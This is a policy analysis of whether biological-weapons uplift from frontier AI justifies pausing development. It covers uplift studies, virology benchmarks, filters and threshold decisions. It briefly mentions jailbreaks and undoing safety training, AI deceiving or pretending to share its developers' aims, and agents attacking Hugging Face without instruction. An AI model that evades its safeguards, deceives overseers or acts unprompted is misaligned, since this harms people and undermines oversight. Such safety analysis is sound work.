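# Biological weapons uplift as a reason to pause frontier AI models

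## What uplift means and where a response could act

A biological weapon is a microbe, virus or toxin used deliberately to cause disease or death. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons, but the Soviet Union ran a huge programme during the Cold War, and terrorist groups and lone individuals have made their own attempts. Some researchers and officials now fear that AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can answer detailed questions about biology, could help a person who would otherwise have failed. Some of them want developers to pause, meaning stop training more capable frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for a set period or until a condition is met.

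Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other available resources, usually the internet alone. Much of the disagreement about a pause is over how large the uplift is, and for whom.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, observed in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every safety framework from a frontier developer refers to biological risk. It gave two reasons for its own concern. A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects. Made-to-order DNA, standard reagent kits and basic laboratory machines have also become cheaper and easier to get, so a lack of materials stops fewer people than it once did. Anthropic still considered the danger a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and acknowledged that its staff disagree about how large it is.

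In August 2026, analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, drew up a plan against AI-aided attacks that covered only events roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). That would mean roughly 90 million deaths or more, using the figure of at least 9 million for COVID-19 that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute gives in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). A poisoning with a toxin, which does not pass from person to person, is a much smaller event, and evidence about one kind of event does not automatically apply to the other.

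### From intention to epidemic

Anyone who sets out to cause an epidemic has to get through several stages: intent, planning, materials, laboratory work and release.

Intent is rare, and Yong-Bee Lim of the Federation of American Scientists calls it the trigger for misuse, whatever a person is capable of. Planning means choosing an aim and gathering the knowledge to pursue it. Materials are the biological and other physical supplies, some of which the law restricts. Laboratory work (often called "wet lab" work to distinguish it from computer work) depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye how far a reaction has gone. Release is also difficult. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, said states remain unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

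An attempt that fails at any of these stages causes no epidemic. Someone with a good plan may still be unable to get the materials or do the laboratory work. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Chaudhry attributes the failure of most attempts outside state programmes to the complexity of the practical stages.

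A hypothetical calculation shows how the odds shrink across the five stages. If a person has a 40% chance of getting through each stage (for intent, a 40% chance of not giving up), the chance of getting through all five is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If an AI model made the planning perfect and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise to about 2.6%, the most that better planning alone could achieve. If planning had started at 90%, perfect advice would have raised the overall chance by only about a ninth. Help therefore matters most at the stages where people usually fail, and a model that excels at an easy stage may change little.

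In real attempts, the chances of success at each stage are not independent, because a person who is good at one stage is probably good at others. Someone who fails can also try again, though this takes more time and money and raises the risk that somebody notices. A model might also prompt an attempt by making it look feasible to a person who would never have started, an effect Guerra lists among those that are hard to assess. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats*, how much AI helps depends on the stage and on what the person or group can already do, and a design made on a computer still needs repeated testing in the real world.

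### Measuring uplift

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes uplift studies as systematic comparisons of how well people do a task with a model and how well they do it with a baseline such as internet access alone. Anthropic justifies using the internet as the baseline by arguing that it is the most easily accessible alternative. Much of what a chatbot can tell people is already online, where they could search for it.

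Suppose 1% of people succeed at some task with the internet, and 3% succeed with the internet and a model. The relative uplift is the ratio of the two success rates, here threefold. The absolute uplift is the difference between them, here two percentage points. Both figures are correct, so the same study could lead to the headline "AI triples success" or "AI barely helps." Out of 1,000 people who try, the model raises the number who succeed from 10 to 30, and the other 970 fail either way. A rise from 50% to 52% is also an absolute uplift of two points, but the relative uplift is only 1.04.

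The ratio is more useful to someone who already has an estimate of the risk without AI, because they can multiply that estimate by it. The difference in percentage points, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the expected number of additional successes. If only five people in the world try, a difference of two points means 0.1 additional successes on average. Whether that is negligible depends on the harm a success would do, and for a pandemic it may not be.

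The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time with the internet alone, 3% with the models people can already use, and 4% with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by one percentage point, or a third, compared with existing models. This gain over existing models is called marginal uplift. It matters for a pause because stopping the training of new models would leave existing ones available.

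In the invented case above, a model that raised the chance of success in both planning and laboratory work from 40% to 70% would raise the overall chance from 1% to about 3%. No study measures all five stages together. International treaties and national security laws limit what researchers may test or publish, so researchers often use harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, and apply the results to the dangerous task. The stand-in usually covers a single stage, or part of one. Studies also go out of date. At a meeting of more than 50 experts that the Federation of American Scientists held in June 2025, one participant said that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The report on the meeting warns policymakers against assuming that impressive answers turn into real ability or that today's bottlenecks will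 last.

### Who the model helps, and to do what

The same model can give different users very different amounts of uplift. RAND's analysts sorted would-be attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology capabilities are close to those of the United States. For most purposes, three kinds of user are enough.

A novice has little or no laboratory experience, though studies define the term differently. Anthropic is concerned with "people with basic STEM backgrounds", who are not quite beginners. Novices have the most to learn, so a model can in principle help them the most, but they can also fail at the most stages.

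A trained scientist already has the laboratory skill and perhaps the laboratory, but might gain speed or competence in a neighbouring field. Filippa Lentzos, who works on science and international security at King's College London, sees AI here as amplifying existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting from *The Guardian*. The same article says experts consider use by organisations that already have the means a more immediate danger than untrained people with chatbots. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or puts the task within novices' reach.

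A state programme has money, staff and facilities, so it needs a chatbot's help less than other actors do, but it can still use AI to speed up its research. RAND's analysts found that states are hard to block but easier to deter, since a government has a lot to lose if others trace an attack back to it. They found that ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt.

These users might also attempt different things. Some might reproduce a known pathogen, from nature or a laboratory. Others might create a new one, either by making a known pathogen more dangerous or by designing something without a close natural relative. The experts whom Digi24 cites think untrained people would most likely stay with what already exists, and they expect wholly new designs to come, over the longer term, from very well-trained groups. For a known pathogen, most of the difficulty lies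 in access and execution. A new one adds a research problem, and nobody can be sure that the design works without making and testing it.

### Chatbots, agents and design tools

The two dangers roughly correspond to two kinds of AI. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from biological design tools, specialised models that learn from biological data and propose proteins or genetic sequences. He argued that language models could lower the barriers to misuse by giving non-experts information and laboratory support. He also argued that the two kinds together could raise the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that a skilled person could achieve, and make it broadly accessible. Much of the later literature uses his terms "barriers" and "ceiling".

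A general chat model answers questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. It can explain a published method, gather scattered sources, or suggest why a procedure went wrong. An agent is a similar model that developers have connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself, such as searching, running programs, operating specialised tools and, in some cases, controlling laboratory equipment. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project of its own accord. The present concern is agents that people direct.

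Biological design tools are narrower and harder for a layperson to use. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, while other tools generate new proteins or whole genomes. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which genome models called Evo 1 and Evo 2 composed complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria, not people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 biological design tools across 76 countries, with almost as many appearing in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Most of them are free to download, and a survey of 375 found that only 3% had any safeguard, according to the International AI Safety Report.

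A relatively small model can do well in biology if its training data are good enough. A pause as defined here applies to frontier models, so it would not by itself stop work on specialised tools. The line between the two is blurring, however, as developers add chat interfaces to design tools and teach agents to run them. People who could not operate such a tool themselves may be able to get its output by asking for it, though the International AI Safety Report finds little research on how much difference this makes.

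### Places to act

An attempt has several stages, so people who want to prevent one can choose where to intervene. Participants at the June 2025 meeting discussed acting upstream, on the AI models; midstream, on suppliers such as companies that make DNA; and downstream, once something has happened. Five measures are under discussion, and several also involve watching for signs of misuse.

- Stop building more capable models. This is the pause, and it acts before a new ability exists.
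- Restrict release. A developer can finish a model but limit who may use or download it, for example through managed access, which opens sensitive abilities only to vetted users; Anthropic keeps protein design out of general access in its most capable model, as Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports.
- Filter outputs. The model stays available while separate software checks questions and answers as they pass and blocks a narrow class of dangerous ones, which requires that the developer still runs the model; with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, it has no such control.
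- Control materials. Governments can license work with dangerous organisms and restrict the export of equipment, and companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer wants and who the customer is, a practice known as DNA synthesis screening.
- Strengthen public-health defence. Early detection of outbreaks, vaccines, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air limit the damage after a release, and RAND's analysts count preparedness as a deterrent too.

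## The argument for a pause, step by step

A pause is the most drastic of these five measures, because it also gives up whatever good the more capable models would have done. Anyone who argues for it on biological grounds has to show that AI makes a successful attack more likely, and then that the other four measures would not deal with the problem well enough. Different writers supply different parts of this argument. Put together, it rests on five premises:

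1. An AI model raises the chance that an attempt to make and release a biological weapon succeeds.
2. Each new generation of models raises that chance beyond what existing models already give.
3. Output filters and release restrictions cannot hold back the added help for long.
4. Controls on materials and public-health defence cannot make up the difference in time, or can do so only at a higher cost than a pause.
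5. A pause would stop the rise, and would cost less than the harm it avoids.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who rejects just one may still have good reason to do something about biological weapons, but not to stop training models.

### One point, not three

Most uplift studies compare a model with the internet, but a pause can prevent only marginal uplift.

In a hypothetical task, 2% of people succeed with the internet alone, 4% with a model that anyone can already download, and 5% with the next frontier model, which nobody has trained yet. Researchers comparing the next model with the internet would report a gain of three percentage points, but a pause today would prevent only one point of that gain, because people could still reach 4% with the downloadable model.

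The one point is only a starting figure. If a further generation would have raised success to 8% a year later, a two-year pause keeps success one point lower in its first year and four points lower in its second. Someone who expects fast progress can therefore favour a pause on evidence that does not persuade someone who expects slower progress.

The figure can also shrink. Suppose the developer of the 4% model runs it behind a filter, and the best downloadable model gives only 3%. A pause that binds only frontier developers would let the makers of downloadable models continue until they too reached 4%. Once training resumes, the next model will still raise the rate to 5% unless someone has used the pause to put a better safeguard in place.

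### What evidence each premise needs

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of conditional pauses in 2023, describes the ideal test of whether AI makes an attempt to produce and release a weapon more likely to succeed. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise, and tell them to make and release a particular weapon, some with the model and some with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this trial, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. The most relevant is laboratory work on a harmless stand-in that poses the same difficulties. The most common and cheapest is a set of chemistry or biology questions. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the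 model would help someone make a weapon.

A high score can also mislead about which stage of an attempt the model helps with. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies and found that they covered only access to information, which is an early stage. It found no study connecting better information to success in the later stages, and none of the studies with an internet control had shown a statistically significant gain. The models in those studies are now old, and researchers have since run larger trials, but evidence about the whole chain is still needed. If the later evidence also showed no gain, biological risk would be no reason to interfere with AI models, though DNA synthesis screening and outbreak detection would still be worthwhile because people can attempt attacks without AI.

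To show that a new generation of models provides additional uplift, researchers would need to give at least three groups the same task: one with the internet, one with the best publicly available model, and one with the new model. Peppin and colleagues could reasonably use the internet as the baseline in 2024, but that is harder to justify once people can download capable models.

A pause has to stop a model before it is built, so even a three-group trial of that model would come too late. Developers would have to extrapolate from earlier generations. Karnofsky mentions another option, in which a human expert stands in for a future model and answers one group's questions by chat while another group works without the expert. He thinks this could show where advice helps most and whether the feared danger is real. It would also give a rough limit, because if beginners do no better with a patient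 expert, a model that merely matches the expert is unlikely to help them either.

Suppose instead that existing models already help a great deal and each new generation adds almost nothing. Then the useful measures are better filters on the models that developers still run and, for downloadable models, stricter control of materials and better public health.

Karnofsky was pessimistic about filters for two reasons. Users can "jailbreak" a model by wording their requests so that it answers questions its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone with a copy of the model itself may also be able to undo that training altogether. Since then, some developers have added separate filtering software. Anthropic began doing so for biological weapons in mid-2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at close to 5% of the expense of running some of its models, according to Observer's *Dario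 Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026).

That is a small burden compared with a halt in training, so an imperfect filter can be the better choice if it holds until stronger safeguards are in place. The relevant evidence is how long skilled testers need to get past the safeguards and how soon a downloadable model catches up with the filtered one. If both take years, developers can keep training and focus on safeguarding the models they release.

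Even supporters of conditional pauses hold the premise about materials and public health tentatively. Karnofsky accepted that tight enough restrictions on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Raj Panjabi, who led biosecurity at the White House under President Biden, wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet removed the physical barriers, since a person still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he also noted that a Senate bill on screening had not moved since January. That delay is evidence that material controls will not arrive in time, but a binding pause would also need legislation, and probably agreement between countries, so it might arrive no sooner. A fair comparison needs dates and budgets for both. If governments could put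 thorough screening in place faster or more cheaply than they could enforce a pause, they should spend the money and political effort on screening.

The remaining premise is that a pause would work without unacceptable downsides. Karnofsky expected a given ability to get cheaper to produce over time, which brings in more developers and makes it less likely that all of them will comply. If only the careful ones stop, the others gain an advantage and develop the ability anyway. Evidence for the premise would include a way to verify that developers had stopped and a count of those who could continue.

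The harm avoided is the number of successes that the pause prevents, times the harm from one success. Karnofsky cites an estimate that COVID-19 had cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. Suppose that every success would cause a pandemic that costly, that the pause lasts two years, and that it prevents the increase of one percentage point in each attempt's chance of success from the invented example. With five attempts a year, the pause prevents 0.1 pandemics on average, or about $1.4 trillion of lost output, besides the deaths. With one attempt every ten years, it prevents 0.002 pandemics, or about $28 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of fifty because they assume different rates of attempts, which uplift trials do not measure.

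A pause would also delay medical treatments, economic growth and other benefits, which are at least as hard to estimate as the risk. Someone who judges these benefits too large to give up could still ask developers to hold back particular releases or train new models more slowly.

### Pledges to stop at a threshold

The clearest argument linking a pause to biological weapons is conditional. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to delay a model's release or further development if the model has a certain dangerous ability and specified safeguards are not yet in place. Karnofsky uses chemical and biological weapons as his worked example.

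Karnofsky's tripwire, the ability that triggers his safeguards, is giving advice good enough that a malicious person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model has this ability may offer it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot meet both conditions should not even keep the model. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this means pausing once there are warning signs that the tripwire is close.

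The argument leads to a pause only if filters and security fail. Karnofsky considers this an appealing compromise between people who disagree about timing. Those who expect models to gain the ability soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who think it may never come would expect to need little more than the tests.

However, a fixed tripwire does not measure marginal uplift. In the invented example, no model reaches the 10% tripwire, although the newest makes an attempt two and a half times as likely to succeed as the internet alone does. Conversely, if people could already download a model that gave a 10% chance of success, a new one that gave 11% would set off the tripwire while adding very little.

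By September 2024 three developers had published policies of roughly this kind, and biology was one of the main grounds in each. OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as one of four risk categories. It promised not to release a model still rated above "medium" after safeguards, and not to continue developing one still rated above "high". Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, made biological weapons its first area of testing, and committed to pausing release and development where necessary. Google DeepMind's policy was more flexible. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further work or add other protocols, and it would decide case by case which safeguards an ability required.

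All of these pledges were voluntary. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to replace them eventually. In the meantime, he suggested an escape clause that would let a developer abandon its commitments if a rival without similar commitments came close to building more capable models. He hoped this situation was not imminent.

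In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change works much like Karnofsky's escape clause, except that it covers the ordinary situation of a close race. It also weakens the case for relying on promises by individual companies, because developers are under the most pressure to keep going when a race is close. It does not show whether a pause covering all developers would be a good idea.

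Triggers need not lead to a pause. Panjabi recalls that when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia in 2023, his team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would justify alerting the President. They did not find it, so he advised waiting. He wants the same discipline for AI, and would watch for three things: someone without advanced expertise using AI to overcome problems that used to require expert judgment, an AI-generated sequence of concern reaching a DNA supplier or automated laboratory, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He pairs these with independent testing before release, tools for tracing designs, and wider screening. He writes only about biology, and his three responses do not include stopping the training of new models.

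*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends that companies act as if they had made conditional pledges in 2020 and now had to honour them. The first trigger it lists is AI that behaves deceptively or only pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that companies should pause development now because models have already done this, or nearly, and nobody knows the right safeguards. Biological risk is not the main reason it gives for a pause.

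### Calls to slow down now

Most prominent calls for a general slowdown are not based on biological risk either. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories cited the risks of propaganda, job losses and loss of control over civilisation, but not biological weapons.

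In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They worry that companies may soon automate AI research, so that AI abilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Their statement doesn't mention biology. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but they don't ask for a slowdown itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Dean Ball, another signatory, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A slowdown to that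 rate would do little to limit marginal uplift.

Amodei's own writing shows that the two concerns can be separate. In a January 2026 essay, he treated biological weapons as one of his biggest fears because AI could in effect turn anyone into a trained virologist. Observer reports that his remedies were models trained never to help with such weapons, filters, legislation, rapid vaccine development and better protective equipment. He also suggested that limiting chip sales to China could give democratic countries time to build AI more carefully, but he was responding to the whole range of dangers.

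By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but he gives two other reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He also says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so biological risk is at most a secondary reason here, and for something short of a pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time to run operations better, work on aligning and understanding models, and do more testing. Only the testing is obviously relevant to biological misuse.

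Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In his view, whether someone can misuse a model to make a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them, so he rejects the premise that filters must fail. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems, but he disagrees with Amodei about later, more capable models.

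Michael Dickens bases his argument mainly on biology. In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), he answers people who want to hurry towards superintelligent AI so that it can protect humanity from engineered plagues. He doubts that models' refusals will prevent misuse, since a user needs to find only one gap and at least one competing developer will probably leave some open. But he calls these issues minor and mainly argues that AI speeds up science as a whole, and that nobody can advance biology while keeping humanity ignorant of exactly the parts a weapon-maker would need. He thinks that no one today could create a pathogen that kills everybody, and that without AI humanity would probably learn how within a hundred years. If AI fits that century of progress into a decade, the knowledge will exist by 2036, even if every model refuses to help.

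This version of the argument depends on whether AI speeds up biological discovery in general, and on whether protection speeds up as much, so trials that give chatbots to novices have almost no bearing on it. Dickens concludes only that accelerating AI is a bad way to reduce biological risk, and he does not call for a pause in the essay. Still, he holds that the risk in 2036 will be higher than if AI had stopped improving, which is a reason for one. He also sees a trade-off. The biological danger is smallest if superintelligent AI arrives soon after AI starts to speed up research and then takes control of everything, but that course leaves people the least time to make the AI itself safe.

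One reader of the essay objected, pointing out that Dickens assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the oversight of it. Another argued that the same reasoning would have condemned the internet in 1995, since by his guess the internet has at least quadrupled the risk of malicious work on pathogens. He also suspected that many people who use the argument mainly fear losing control of AI and have taken up biology as a more respectable reason to ban it. That suspicion does not refute the argument, but his test for sincerity is useful. He holds that a person worried about biology in particular should be able to name the countermeasures that need more time.

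A third reader agreed with most of the analysis but objected to treating the choice as only one between faster and slower development. Developers could gather data and train models for defence, and institutions could use those models to watch for early signs of dangerous work. He thought this could gain a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount. Whether it would gain more time than a pause depends partly on whether AI helps defenders before it helps attackers.

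## Tests of the models and developers' threshold decisions

Developers can test a model's knowledge of biology without human users. They give the model questions or tasks, score its answers and compare the score with that of human experts. This is much quicker and cheaper than a trial with people, so developers repeat it for each new model. The score does not measure how much a person could do with the model's knowledge.

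### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. Fifty-seven virologists helped write its 322 questions, according to *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by people who worked on the test. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as an experiment that has gone wrong, and many include an image. The virologists often drew on difficulties from their own research and aimed for questions that a web search would not easily answer. They left out explicitly hazardous material.

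Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones to get the mark. The human experts averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own subfields, excluding any they had written or reviewed.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, did better than 53% of the experts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 75th percentile, and OpenAI's o1 reached the 89th. OpenAI's o3, released eleven months after GPT-4o, did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. AI Frontiers reports this result as the 95th percentile.

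The essay treats these scores as a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology. It argues that only a few hundred people from the top virology programmes used to have that skill, that chatbots now offer it to hundreds of millions, and that the risk of a deliberate release has therefore grown by orders of magnitude. This counts everyone with access to a chatbot as a virologist. A user still has to notice that an experiment has failed, describe the failure accurately and carry out the advice by hand, and very few of those hundreds of millions have a laboratory or any wish to cause harm. The essay accepts that no freely available model could, on its own, make and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

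Scores rose further in 2026 and then levelled off. The table combines results from two Anthropic system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. One is for Claude Mythos 5, from June, and the other is for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September. Anthropic changed how it runs the test between the two cards, so some models have two scores.

| Test-taker | Original set-up | Updated set-up |
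|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 22% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

Changing the set-up reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. The test can therefore show that all of these models know far more than the average expert, but not that the newest one adds anything to the previous one, which is the comparison that matters for a pause.

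Other developers report similar results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places Beam among the highest scorers, though only on the 107 questions that need no image. Experts averaged 21.1% on those questions.

### Which tests have stopped being useful

Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it matches the expert average, and its models have scored well above that since 2025. They still get about two in five questions wrong, but every frontier model now reaches the threshold, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

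By April 2025, models scored close to or above human experts on several older tests. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests concepts relevant to weapons, o1 scored about 87% and experts 60%. On ProtocolQA, which is about laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78% and experts 79%. On BioLP-bench, which is harder, o4-mini scored 34% and experts 38%.

Anthropic also uses two long virology tasks that a model must complete from beginning to end, and it treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81, and 0.91 on the second. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gives credit for, rather than to reduced capability. Mythos 5.1 scored above 0.80 on both. Anthropic plans to retire another test, in which a model designs DNA fragments, because it doubts that a good score means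 the designs would work biologically.

Newer tests measure whether a model can help with something that does not yet exist. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs delivery vehicles for gene therapy, built two such tests for Anthropic using unpublished data, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. One requires the model to work out from a small set of measurements why some RNA sequences score higher than others, and then propose better ones. Dyno had already given this test to 57 people at the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 outperformed three-quarters of them at designing sequences and more than 90% at predicting scores.

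The other task is to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble properly. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten the specialised protein model used as the baseline. Anthropic describes both tasks as early, "necessary but insufficient" indicators of an ability to design new biological sequences.

### Help with known weapons and help with new ones

Developers use such results, along with other evidence, to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The main barrier to a new kind of weapon is now expertise that few people have. A model has CB-2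 capabilities if it can provide that expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit a world-leading specialist.

OpenAI's "High" level is close to CB-1. According to the definition for biology that BGR, a technology news site, quoted in June 2025, a model is High if it could give a beginner with basic training in the field "meaningful assistance" in making a biological or chemical threat.

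None of these definitions includes a number, unlike Karnofsky's tripwire of a 10% chance of success. They use the words "significantly" and "meaningful", so the developer has to judge how much help is too much, and a test score alone does not settle that. OpenAI still rated o3 below High in June 2025, two months after the VCT result.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3. Its tests no longer let it rule out that the model could seriously help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers the evidence for the decision, which included knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, and trials with human participants. Anthropic kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at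 the same time, under weaker protections.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could provide meaningful help. It then did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

### What "cannot rule out" means

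Developers make these decisions because they lack reassuring evidence. When a model passes the knowledge tests, the developer loses the reassurance a poor score would have given and learns little else. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI. A model that raised the rate to 1.1% and one that raised it to 5% might both pass every test, and the developer would say that it could not rule out serious help from either. That phrase therefore does not measure uplift, and citing it as proof that a model is dangerous is a mistake.

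It can still be a good reason to act. If a filter adds about 5% to the cost of running a model, as Amodei estimated, a developer can reasonably install one without knowing whether the true figure is 1.1% or 5%. AI Frontiers adds that safeguards take months to build and test, so a developer that waits for proof will get them too late. This is a strong argument for preparing early and accepting some false alarms. A pause costs far more than a filter, so the size of the uplift matters much more when deciding whether to pause.

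OpenAI was able to resolve this kind of doubt about a model's cyber capabilities. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, and less than a month later it called the model, GPT-6 Astra, its first to reach that level (OpenAI, 2026). Testers can measure cyber capabilities by having a model attack a practice network, but they cannot test biological capabilities the same way, because that would mean letting a model help make a weapon to see whether it works. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic was still writing that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether its models have CB-1 capabilities.

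According to Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), Anthropic used firmer language in its October filing for a stock market listing, writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance to people seeking such weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and companies write the risk sections of these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence that Anthropic had found something new.

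### The decisions of 2026

By 2026, threshold decisions about known weapons had become routine for the largest models, but decisions about novel weapons were difficult. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors who wanted a novel weapon. It rated the risk from known weapons, with its safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low but with substantial uncertainty.

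Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, as a striking leap over earlier models. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the card, lists the CB-1 threshold as likely crossed.

The closest decision came in June, when Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 was limited to approved users. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and concluded that it did not cross CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than before. The strongest evidence that the model did cross CB-2 was a planning exercise in which biologists working with it did as well as or better than specialists. The main evidence against was that the model produced few original ideas and recovered badly from serious errors.

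A model can be below CB-2 and still give real uplift. Anthropic did not class Mythos 5 as CB-2 under its policy because it judged that the model could not replace most kinds of world-class expert. But it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and materially raise their chances of success. It rated the risk as low but higher than for any earlier model, and restricted the model's most advanced biology capabilities to vetted users.

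Mythos 5.1 followed in September with modest gains, and Anthropic made the same two decisions. Biology specialists who probed it gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Anthropic found that it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it, and that it sometimes misreported what published studies had found, an error that only someone who knows the field would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, gives the same result, for much the same reasons.

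Not all smaller models get this treatment. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

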